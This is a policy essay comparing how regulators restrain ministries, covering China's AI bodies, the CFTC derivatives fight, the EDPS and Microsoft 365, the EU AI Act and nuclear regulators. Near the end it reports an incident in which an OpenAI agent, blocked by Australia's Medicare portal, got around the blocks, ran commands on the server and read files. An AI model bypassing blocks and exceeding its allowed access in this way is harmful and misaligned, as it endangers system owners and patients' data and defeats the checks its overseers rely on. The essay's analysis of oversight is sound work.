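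The NDRC has its own connections to the top of the party. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, used to run it, and his protégé runs it now. Ding Xuexiang, who oversees it for the State Council, sits on the Politburo's Standing Committee, as Cai Qi does. If the CAC took a dispute with the NDRC to its commission, it could set one Standing Committee member against another. Neither body could be sure of winning, so both have good reason to settle beforehand.

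China's AI safety association is a further sign of the NDRC's growing role. In 2024, foreign contacts told Chinese officials that China would need an AI safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Several parts of the government reportedly competed to own it. They settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which opened at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC. Its members include influential laboratories and testing centres, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sheehan cannot tell whether the association has any power beyond that of its members, and it has no known authority to give orders to developers.

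### How ministries issue rules together

When a subject falls within the authority of more than one ministry, China's Legislation Law requires the ministries to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. The heads of all the issuing bodies sign a joint rule, so each has to consent. The CAC itself drafted the AI rules up to 2023, often with experts from institutes under other ministries, and brought the ministries in as co-signatories at the end. Sheehan thinks this secures their support and gives the CAC more help with enforcement.

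Co-signing also gives the other ministries bargaining power. If one refuses to sign, the CAC has to change the text, remove the part that concerns that ministry or appeal to a higher leader. Companies don't sign the rules, but they can take their complaints to whichever ministry is most sympathetic. The CAC may still prefer co-signing, because otherwise it would need help enforcing rules from ministries that had no part in making them.

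The government's 2026 policy on AI agents shows the same arrangement. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued it on 8 May as "implementation opinions". Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the policy as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The NDRC leads that campaign, which aims for an adoption rate above 70 per cent for agents and similar products by 2027.

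Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains the full text of the opinions, which have 38 numbered items. Ten are listed under security, and 19 describe places to use agents, from factories to courts. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide together where agents may operate, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. A hospital agent would thus involve the health authorities as well as the CAC. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

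The May document commits three bodies to a common policy, but it still needs further rules to bind companies. Opinions issued by Chinese administrative agencies are not usually legally enforceable, according to DigiChina, so a company that ignored the document would break the law only if some other rule applied.

A national AI law could settle which body is in charge. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one, then delayed it as the government turned towards growth. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* found no comprehensive AI law as of January 2026. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect that month added a brief, general article on AI. China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, along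 with rules on data, computing power and algorithms. Whether the plan leads to one law or several, any law would pass through the State Council and the national legislature, where the economic ministries could again argue for a share of the authority.

### From political content to loss of control

The CAC built its tests to stop models from producing forbidden political content. It is less clear whether it could use these tests against loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

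Companies already have to register and test many models before release, so the CAC could add tests without building a new system. Its technical bodies have begun preparing some. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity centre under the CAC, published a framework of AI risks that included loss of human control. A new TC260 working group is turning the framework into standards. Sheehan expects this group to become important in how China handles the risks of the most capable models.

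When the CAC released the opinions on agents, one of its officials also warned publicly of *xingwei shikong*, which Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates as "behavioral loss-of-control". The official listed it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, so the phrase may refer only to failures such as an agent deleting the wrong files or making a payment nobody approved.

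The CAC's political support on censorship is harder to extend to the risk of losing control of AI than its testing system is. Party leaders agree that models must not undermine the party, so a ministry gains little by opposing the CAC on censorship, but leaders agree much less about loss of control. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the catastrophic scenarios overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or switch it off. A ministry that wanted a model released could cite those experts against the CAC.

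The technical work is different too. An inspector can ask a model about Tiananmen and read the answer, but a model's answers may not reveal what it would do with access to a company's computers. Sheehan reported in 2023 that CAC officials understood little of the details when they first met companies about their algorithms, and that company staff resorted to metaphors. He also doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content. Its officials have had several years to learn, and by 2026 he found that the CAC and its technical bodies had widened their work to cyberattacks, psychological harm and agents. But he was describing frameworks and standards, which are easier to write than to enforce against a company that an economic ministry supports.

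The CAC does not publish a list of the models it has rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped one over loss of control. The scope of the 2023 generative AI rules may limit the CAC more than any lack of skill. The rules do not apply to a model that a developer uses only inside the company, for example to write software or run experiments, even if it is the company's most capable model. If such a model escaped its developer's control before it was offered to the public, the CAC's pre-release tests would come too late.

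## When a regulator must constrain other parts of government

China's ministries bargain with one another because ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders. In many other countries, rank has less legal force, and a small agency can bind a large ministry if a statute says so. How well this works depends on which powers the statute gives the agency and what happens if the ministry refuses to cooperate.

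### Legal tools between public bodies

A duty to consult requires a ministry to ask for the regulator's opinion before acting. For example, the European Commission must consult the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees EU institutions' handling of personal data, on draft laws that affect privacy. The EDPS counted a record number of these consultations in 2025. The Commission is free to ignore the EDPS's opinion. If it fails to consult, a court might annul the measure, but the Commission could then consult the EDPS and adopt the same text. The ministry therefore has the final say on substance. The regulator gains some time and, if it publishes its opinion, perhaps some public support.

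A duty to obtain consent is much stronger, because the ministry cannot lawfully act until the regulator agrees. Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications has no effect until a judicial commissioner approves it, except in urgent cases. But a ministry may act without asking for consent. According to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the Commission sent personal data to Microsoft in the United States under contract clauses that needed the EDPS's authorisation, which it never obtained. The EDPS did not formally find the breach until March 2024, long after the Commission had sent the data.

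A regulator can use a binding order to require another public body, such as a ministry, to do something or to stop. The order usually stands unless a court suspends or annuls it, so the regulator starts with the advantage. If the ministry neither appeals nor obeys, the regulator needs a court or a penalty to enforce the order.

Fines work less well on ministries than on companies. A ministry pays with public money, often into the same treasury that funds it, and has no shareholders to object. The law may also forbid such fines. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held, in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, that Ohio could not fine the federal energy department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly allowed it. Within months, Congress amended the hazardous waste law to allow such fines.

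The last resort is to refer the dispute to a court or the cabinet. A court favours the side with the better legal case, which helps a regulator with a clear statute, but a ruling can take years. In cabinet, the side that persuades the head of government wins. Rank matters again there, because a regulator seldom has a seat.

A legislature can take any of these tools away, so a ministry with enough support there can have the regulator's authority removed instead of obeying or suing the regulator. The US Treasury did this in a dispute over derivatives.

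### The derivatives dispute of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Two parties can trade one on an exchange or agree it privately, "over the counter". In a swap, a typical private contract, one company pays another a fixed interest rate and receives a variable one.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a futures contract was generally legal only on an exchange that the CFTC supervised. In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from this rule without settling whether they were futures. If a court decided that a swap was a future and no exemption applied, the party losing money on the swap might have been able to walk away from it. Banks therefore had some reason to fear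 any review of the exemption.

In April 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked other financial officials whether the government was monitoring these private contracts closely enough. Handwritten notes of the meeting survive in the Clinton Presidential Library, though nobody knows who took them or how accurately they record what people said. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that, according to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin described the financial community as "petrified". He warned that if Born asked for public comments, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Born thought he was asking her not to uphold the law. Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan worried that the business would move to London.

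Born went ahead on 7 May, when the CFTC (1998) published a "concept release", a list of questions for public comment, to help it decide whether to change its approach. The release proposed no rule. The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998), in *Joint Statement*, expressed "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC argued that the CFTC had no authority over traditional swaps because they were not futures, and said the industry overwhelmingly agreed.

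By June the three bodies had drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from making rules on the subject until after the 2000 fiscal year. Some White House staff had doubts. Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser, wrote that the Treasury's argument would rule out discussing regulation of any market, since any discussion might unsettle it. She also noted that a pension fund could lose heavily while the government was still studying the problem.

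In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) told the House banking committee on 24 July that a bill before it would prevent the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later she criticised the Treasury's proposal in testimony to the Senate agriculture committee, which oversaw her agency.

In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private firms. Born had wanted to examine this kind of danger, but in October Congress put a six-month moratorium on CFTC action into a spending bill so that the working group of financial regulators could study the matter first.

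Born left in June 1999. In November the working group recommended removing many derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. The CFTC's new chair, William Rainer, signed the report alongside the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act put the recommendation into law.

### Rank, mandate and support in Congress

Rubin outranked Born but could not order her to withdraw the release, because the CFTC was an independent commission outside the Treasury. In April he and two other powerful officials told her not to publish it, but she did. His rank helped him more later. POGO reports that he discussed the proposed legislation with the director of the National Economic Council, the president's main economic coordinator. Born could testify to Congress too, but she had no comparable support inside the administration.

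The CFTC's mandate was clear for futures but unclear for swaps, which gave its opponents a credible legal argument. A court could have settled the question eventually, but a request for comments gave a court little to rule on. An explicit statute would have made the joint statement harder to write, but it would not have protected Born for long, because Congress could have repealed it.

The outcome depended on support in Congress, and Born had little, even from the committees that oversaw her agency. At a U.S. Senate hearing in early 2000, the agriculture committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, recalled that he and his House counterpart had asked the Treasury for the study partly because the CFTC might try to regulate these contracts on its own. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, that the industry's opposition to regulation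 had been insurmountable. Congress might therefore have stopped the CFTC even if the Treasury had stayed neutral. But because the Treasury, the central bank and the securities regulator all opposed her, legislators could easily side with the industry and say they were following expert advice.

The change of leadership at the CFTC also mattered. Its new head had signed the recommendation by the time Congress passed permanent legislation in 2000, so no regulator was still defending the agency's jurisdiction.

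The private derivatives market then grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. These are notional amounts, the sums on which the parties calculate their payments, and they greatly exceed the money at risk. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had $79 billion of derivatives exposure to mortgage products. The inquiry commission, of which Born was a member, called the 2000 act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Bill Clinton said in 2010 that he had been wrong to take his advisers' side on derivatives. This does not prove that the CFTC would have prevented AIG's losses, since in 1998 it had only asked questions and might never have agreed on a rule. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC authority over most of the swaps market.

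### The EDPS against the European Commission

The EDPS had a clearer mandate in its dispute with the European Commission. A 2018 EU regulation puts the Commission's handling of personal data under the EDPS's supervision and allows the EDPS to give the Commission binding orders.

In May 2021 the EDPS began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The year before, in the Schrems II case, the EU's Court of Justice had tightened the conditions for sending personal data abroad. On 8 March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had not properly specified which data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes, and had failed to work out which data would go to whom in which countries.

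The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to bring its use of the software into line with the law by 9 December 2024. It also ordered the Commission to suspend, by the same date, data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an "adequacy decision", a formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough.

The suspension did not apply to most transfers to Microsoft in the United States, because an adequacy decision covered them. The Commission itself makes these decisions, and it had made this one in July 2023 for US companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules, as Microsoft had. The EDPS also avoided an immediate shutdown so as not to disrupt the Commission's work.

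The Commission took the EDPS to the EU's General Court in May 2024, and Microsoft brought its own case, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. Suing in that court does not automatically suspend a decision, so the Commission still had to prepare to comply. It submitted a compliance report on 6 December, three days before the deadline, and spent the next seven months answering questions about it.

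*Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) ended the case on 11 July 2025. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, concluded that the Commission now controlled its use of the software. The Commission had specified the data and the purposes, given Microsoft binding instructions and limited transfers to countries named in the contract. Microsoft had moved more of the work inside the EU. Occasional transfers to countries without an adequacy decision could continue under an exception for "important reasons of public interest". Some of the measures he accepted were scheduled but not yet in place.

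The Commission kept Microsoft 365, and the EDPS secured a better contract, which other EU institutions can also use. The order achieved more than China's halt to 30 construction projects in 2005, which mostly led to late paperwork. But the EDPS had examined only some of the Commission's legal duties, and it warned in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) that closing the case did not confirm compliance with the rest.

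PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* criticizes the closure more directly. A month earlier, a Microsoft France executive had said under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. The objection has some force, because a contract with the Commission cannot cancel an order from a US court. The new terms still have value, since they cut the number of transfers and require Microsoft to tell the Commission about most demands for data.

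The possible fines are too small to explain why the Commission complied. Under the 2018 regulation, the EDPS can fine an institution for ignoring an order, but only up to €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. The Commission more likely complied because it enforces EU law against companies and governments, so defying an order under that law would have been very awkward. It could also meet the EDPS's demands without giving up the software.

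Born's opponents could ask Congress to stop the CFTC before it had made a rule. The European Commission had no equivalent option. It could propose a change to the 2018 regulation, but the European Parliament and the member states would have had to adopt it, probably long after the deadline and under press scrutiny.

Wiewiórowski's own position was weak. His term ended in early December 2024, days before the deadline, and he was seeking reappointment from a shortlist drawn up by the Commission, according to Euronews (2025). The member states backed him. A parliamentary committee gave 32 votes to Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, 30 to a former vice-president of the French data protection authority, and 26 to Wiewiórowski, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. heise online's *Too critical?*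 reports the vote alongside his firm stance on Microsoft. The 30 votes for the former French regulator make it doubtful that the committee simply wanted someone more lenient. But a supervisor who depends on other institutions for his next term has a reason to avoid a long fight with them, whether or not that affected this case. He was still in office on an expired term in October 2026, when Kelber (2026), formerly Germany's data protection commissioner, wrote that this was how to damage an independent authority.

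### How the EU AI Act treats governments

The EU AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but it exempts some of the authorities' work and applies weaker rules to some of the rest.

The AI Act's broadest exemption is for defence and national security. Article 2(3), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also says that the act does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security".

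The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, the act applies to that use. The exemption also refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model to the public probably can't escape the rules on models by also selling it to a defence ministry. The act doesn't cover a system that a ministry builds and keeps for military use, however dangerous it is.

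Police and border agencies remain inside the act, with special rules:

- **Live identification in public places.** Article 5 bans the police from using facial recognition and similar systems in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Each use needs approval from "a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding". In an emergency the police may start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data.
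- **Urgent use of high-risk systems.** These are systems for purposes that the act considers dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Article 46 lets the police put one into service before the usual checks if lives are at risk, provided they seek authorisation during or soon after its use.
- **Registration.** Article 49 puts police, migration and border systems in "a secure non-public section of the EU database", so the public cannot see which systems an agency has.
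- **Inspection.** Article 74 gives oversight of these systems to data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence. Under Article 78, if a police or immigration agency develops a system itself, the technical files stay on its premises, but inspectors with security clearance can read or copy them.

These rules mostly restrict what the public can see, while the regulator keeps its access. It is not yet known whether national regulators will use that access. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The July 2026 amendments also postponed the main duties for police and border systems to December 2027.

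Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities and bodies". Under EU data protection law, which offers the same choice, Germany generally rules out such fines, Poland caps them at 100,000 złoty for most public bodies, and Ireland allows up to €1 million. A police force in one country could therefore pay a substantial fine for a breach of the AI Act that would bring no fine in another.

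For AI systems that the EU's own institutions use, Article 3(48) of the AI Act gives the role of national authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Article 100 caps its fines at €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches, while the limits for companies start at €35 million and €15 million and rise with turnover. Fines on an institution go into the general EU budget, which funds most of the institutions, and must not affect the institution's "effective operation". The Microsoft case suggests that the EDPS will have to rely mainly on its orders.

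### The case for the exemptions

Secrecy is the most obvious argument for exempting defence and intelligence from inspection, but it justifies only limiting who inspects their systems. A file explaining how a targeting system works and where it fails would be very useful to an enemy, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Article 78 already allows cleared inspectors to examine police files on site, and a defence ministry could admit a few inspectors on the same terms. Leaks would still be possible, so the most sensitive systems might need an even smaller group.

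Some defenders of the exemptions argue that a regulator should not be able to veto a weapon in wartime, because voters cannot remove a regulator as they can a government that defends the country badly. But voters can hardly judge a minister's decisions about systems that neither they nor their representatives know exist. A second argument is that EU treaty law makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which leaves EU legislators little room to regulate it. This is a strong argument against an EU regulator, but a country can still create its own.

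Defence ministries can also point out that they already have overseers. Countries that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful under international law, and many intelligence services have their own watchdogs. A second regulator could duplicate this work or contradict it. But the state that wants the weapon carries out the legal review, and the review need not cover whether an AI system might behave unpredictably or resist being switched off, which an AI safety regulator would want to know.

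A government could accept much of this case and still allow some outside control. US hazardous waste law applies to military bases, but the president can exempt one in the "paramount interest of the United States". Each exemption lasts a year at most, and the president must report it to Congress. Clinton granted one in 1995 for a secret air force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, and he and his successors renewed it. An AI law on this model would let elected leaders overrule the regulator on defence, but they would have to put each decision on record and renew it every year.

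## Regulators housed in ministries that promote the industry

Born's commission and the EDPS were at least separate from the bodies they tried to restrain. Other regulators belong to a ministry or department whose job is to promote the industry they regulate. South Korea's science ministry and the EU AI Office are in this position, as nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan once were.

### The conflict-of-mandate argument

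The case against this arrangement is short:

1. A government judges a ministry that promotes an industry mainly by how fast the industry grows.
2. That ministry controls the regulator's staff, budget and head.
3. The regulator will therefore soften safety decisions that would slow the industry down.

A regulator can soften a decision by delaying it, attaching weaker conditions or never opening the case, so outsiders seldom see it happen.

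A ministry that promotes an industry may plausibly put growth ahead of safety, because voters can see new factories before the next election but can't see the accidents that regulation prevented. Still, a bad accident can ruin the industry the ministry promotes. Japan got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and none in 2014. A far-sighted industry minister would therefore want a strict regulator, but the minister who benefits from a lax decision has usually left office by the time an accident happens.

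The claim about control is easier to check, because one can look up who hires and pays the staff and who appoints the head. These arrangements vary, and a statute can protect a regulator's budget or its head even if the regulator is housed in a ministry.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the ministry uses its control to favour growth, or if the regulator's officials expect it to. Officials who hope to advance within the ministry may be lenient without being told to. But a regulator can also be lenient because companies know more than it does, or because the whole cabinet wants growth, and moving the regulator to another ministry would fix neither problem. The nuclear industry offers the best test, because two governments separated promotion of the industry from its regulation while the reactors stayed much the same.

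### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations and keep them safe. The commission was a separate agency, not part of a ministry, but this sharpened the conflict because the same five commissioners decided both matters.

In 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission granted the construction permit anyway and kept the committee's letter from the public. It argued that the company would still need a licence to operate the reactor,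 and that the safety questions could be settled by then. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has spent millions on a reactor, the momentum is on its side. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without serious harm to anyone outside the plant.

The commission's budget gives more direct evidence of how promotion can weaken safety work. In 1961 the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the reactor development division kept control of the money for safety research, so the regulatory staff could not simply pay for the experiments they needed. Milton Shaw, who ran that division, thought the safety of ordinary reactors was largely settled and favoured spending on the breeder reactor. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor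 core. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that its rules on emergency cooling rested on too little evidence.

The commission tightened the cooling rules in December 1973, while it was still both promoting and regulating the industry. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The conflict of mandates therefore did not block every stricter rule, although this one took long public hearings.

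Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, with its own research budget, and another agency took over development. Congress did this partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, politicians of both parties wanted a single agency for energy research.

The split did not quickly change how the regulators thought. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny found that a promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited its staff and rules from the Atomic Energy Commission. The regulator became much stricter after the accident. It stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes at existing plants. The accident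 probably contributed more to this change than the split did, though an agency with a mandate to promote nuclear power would have found the licensing pause harder to justify.

### Japan's nuclear regulators

Japan kept nuclear regulation and promotion in one ministry for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency opened in 2001 inside the industry ministry, as part of the energy agency that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between safety posts and other posts in the ministry, so an inspector who made trouble for a power company might later work for officials responsible for that company's success.

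The ministry's officials sometimes sided with the industry. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the ministry that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden damage at one of them. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public did not hear about it until 2002. Another company, Chubu Electric, revealed in 2011 that the safety agency had asked it in 2007 to fill a public meeting on nuclear fuel with supporters.

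The agency's most damaging failure was not ordering TEPCO to protect the Fukushima Daiichi plant from tsunamis. Both had known since 2006 that a wave high enough to reach the site could cut off all the plant's electricity, which it needed to cool its reactors. In March 2011 such a wave struck, and three reactors melted down.

In 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident man-made and found that the operators had captured the regulators. It criticised the industry ministry's double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, but it put much of the blame on the regulators' lack of expertise. TEPCO, the plant's operator, understood its reactors far better than the officials did and used this advantage to weaken or postpone new rules.

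The host ministry seems to have been only part of the problem. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked the agency's work from outside the industry ministry, said in its 1990 guidelines that designers need not plan for a long loss of power. When it reconsidered this a few years later, it asked the power companies to help write the reasons for leaving the guidelines unchanged. The commission could only advise and had a small staff, so it still relied on the companies despite its independence from the ministry.

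Parliament replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a separate five-member commission. It is attached to the environment ministry but does not take instructions from it. The law also bars the authority's staff, in principle, from moving back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. As in the United States, most of the first staff came from the old safety agency, but the new rule meant their careers no longer depended on the industry ministry.

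The authority showed its independence most clearly in November 2024, when it refused to let the Japan Atomic Power Company restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. It was the first refusal under the rules adopted after the accident. Those rules forbid important reactor buildings above a fault that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The company had applied in 2015, and the authority suspended the review after finding that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples. It eventually refused the application because the company had not ruled out that a nearby fault was active and ran beneath the reactor.

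In both the Tsuruga decision and the 1956 decision near Detroit, experts could not rule out a danger at the site. The American commission let the company build and promised to settle the question later. The Japanese authority refused approval until the company could settle it, against the wishes of a government that had by then returned to promoting nuclear power.

Besides separating the regulator, however, Japan had rewritten its safety rules, and officials remembered Fukushima. The authority has not always resisted the government either. By the time it refused Tsuruga, it had cleared 17 other reactors, though those may have been the right decisions. The industry ministry wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years, and in February 2023 the authority's members voted four to one for a plan that allowed it. The authority's staff had met ministry officials several times before the members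 publicly discussed the plan, although the 2012 reform was supposed to make such private meetings unnecessary.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also runs programmes to help European technology companies grow. The office itself supervises general-purpose models and also promotes AI. According to the OECD, it manages the Apply AI Alliance, a forum for spreading the use of AI, and coordinates a network of "AI Factories", which give developers access to supercomputers. In its 2024 structure, one unit dealt with regulation and one with safety, while the other three dealt with research, innovation and AI for social good.

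DG CNECT partly controls the office. The office's staff are Commission staff, and their director reports to the head of DG CNECT. But the Commission formally decides on fines, and its other members include those responsible for justice and competition. DG CNECT could discourage a case before it reached them but could not openly let a company off without their agreement.

Japan's industry ministry regulated Japanese power companies, whereas most frontier AI developers are American. A European department that wants local AI companies to grow has little reason to protect OpenAI and more reason to protect Mistral, a French developer. Its conflicting mandates may therefore make it lenient towards European developers rather than towards all developers.

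There is already some evidence of softening. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the amendments that, in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. But a regulator with no interest in growth might have asked for a shorter delay or for temporary rules. Decisions on individual companies would be a better test, but the office could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

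### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT fits the argument most closely, because it both promotes the AI industry and regulates it. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) reports that the cabinet approved a reorganisation on 30 September 2025 that made the ministry one of only two bodies at deputy-prime-minister level and gave it authority to direct other parts of the government on AI policy. The change followed President Lee Jae Myung's campaign promise to speed up the country's development of AI, so he will almost certainly judge the ministry by its progress towards that goal.

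The ministry also chooses which companies to support. In August 2025 it picked five teams to build Korean general-purpose models with state help, including one led by LG AI Research. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until that summer. His background gives him more technical knowledge than most ministers. But if one of these models proved dangerous, he would have to act against a project his own ministry had selected, and perhaps against his former colleagues.

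The fines would give him little leverage, because they stop at 30 million won (about $20,300) and are on hold for at least the law's first year. After that, a company can be fined only if it fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a required local representative or ignores an order from the ministry. A developer therefore can't be fined for neglecting the safety duties for the most powerful models unless it also ignores an order.

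The ministry's new rank gives it more power but does not determine how it will use that power. A deputy prime minister who wanted to stop a dangerous model would meet far less resistance from colleagues than Born met from the Treasury, but he could also use his authority to tell other ministries not to slow down AI. South Korea's privacy commission, which is separate from the science ministry, got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025. This is weak evidence that separating regulators from the ministries that promote the industry helps, because DeepSeek was a foreign company that no Korean ministry had a reason to defend.

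### Australia after the Medicare incident

In Australia, industry minister Ed Husic proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, put them on hold in a national AI plan in December 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). That two ministers in the same post took opposite positions counts against the idea that a ministry's mandate determines its policy, although the position that business preferred won.

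In July 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved the work into his own department. A new Office of AI there would draft national AI standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. OpenAI's agent had breached the Medicare portal by then, but the government did not yet know.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics for researchers, blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent then got around the blocks. OpenAI later explained that the agent had run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found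 no sign that it had seen patients' records.

Documents released to parliament in November show how slowly news of the breach travelled. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian time. In US time, the breach happened on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
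| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the fault and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) adds that Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to discuss collaboration with OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and other technology executives. OpenAI had recorded the breach weeks before, but Marles's office did not hear of it until 19 September.

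Conflicting mandates explain little of this delay. OpenAI took most of that time to notice the breach and then report it. The AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, heard late because Services Australia had not thought to contact it. When a minister's adviser asked whether the institute had been involved, Services Australia's security chief replied that he had concentrated on confirming and fixing the fault. A duty to report quickly could have removed much of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Shortening the 54 days before that record would also require a legal duty on developers to monitor their agents.

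The regulator that the government announced on 10 November would enforce incident reporting and independent evaluations. Companies would also have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards, according to Piper Alderman. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that did not. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department. One was to consider a new criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm, Information Age reports.

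The government has yet to decide where the regulator will sit, how large its penalties will be, which companies count as frontier developers and when the duties will begin. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) quotes Olivia Shen, a national security expert, who suggests the government may use its proposed social media fines, of up to A$109.2 million, as a benchmark. She expects complaints of a "slap on the wrist" if the AI fines are lower, and fears for investment if they are much higher. The EU's limit of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed A$109.2 million for any company with turnover above about A$3.6 billion.

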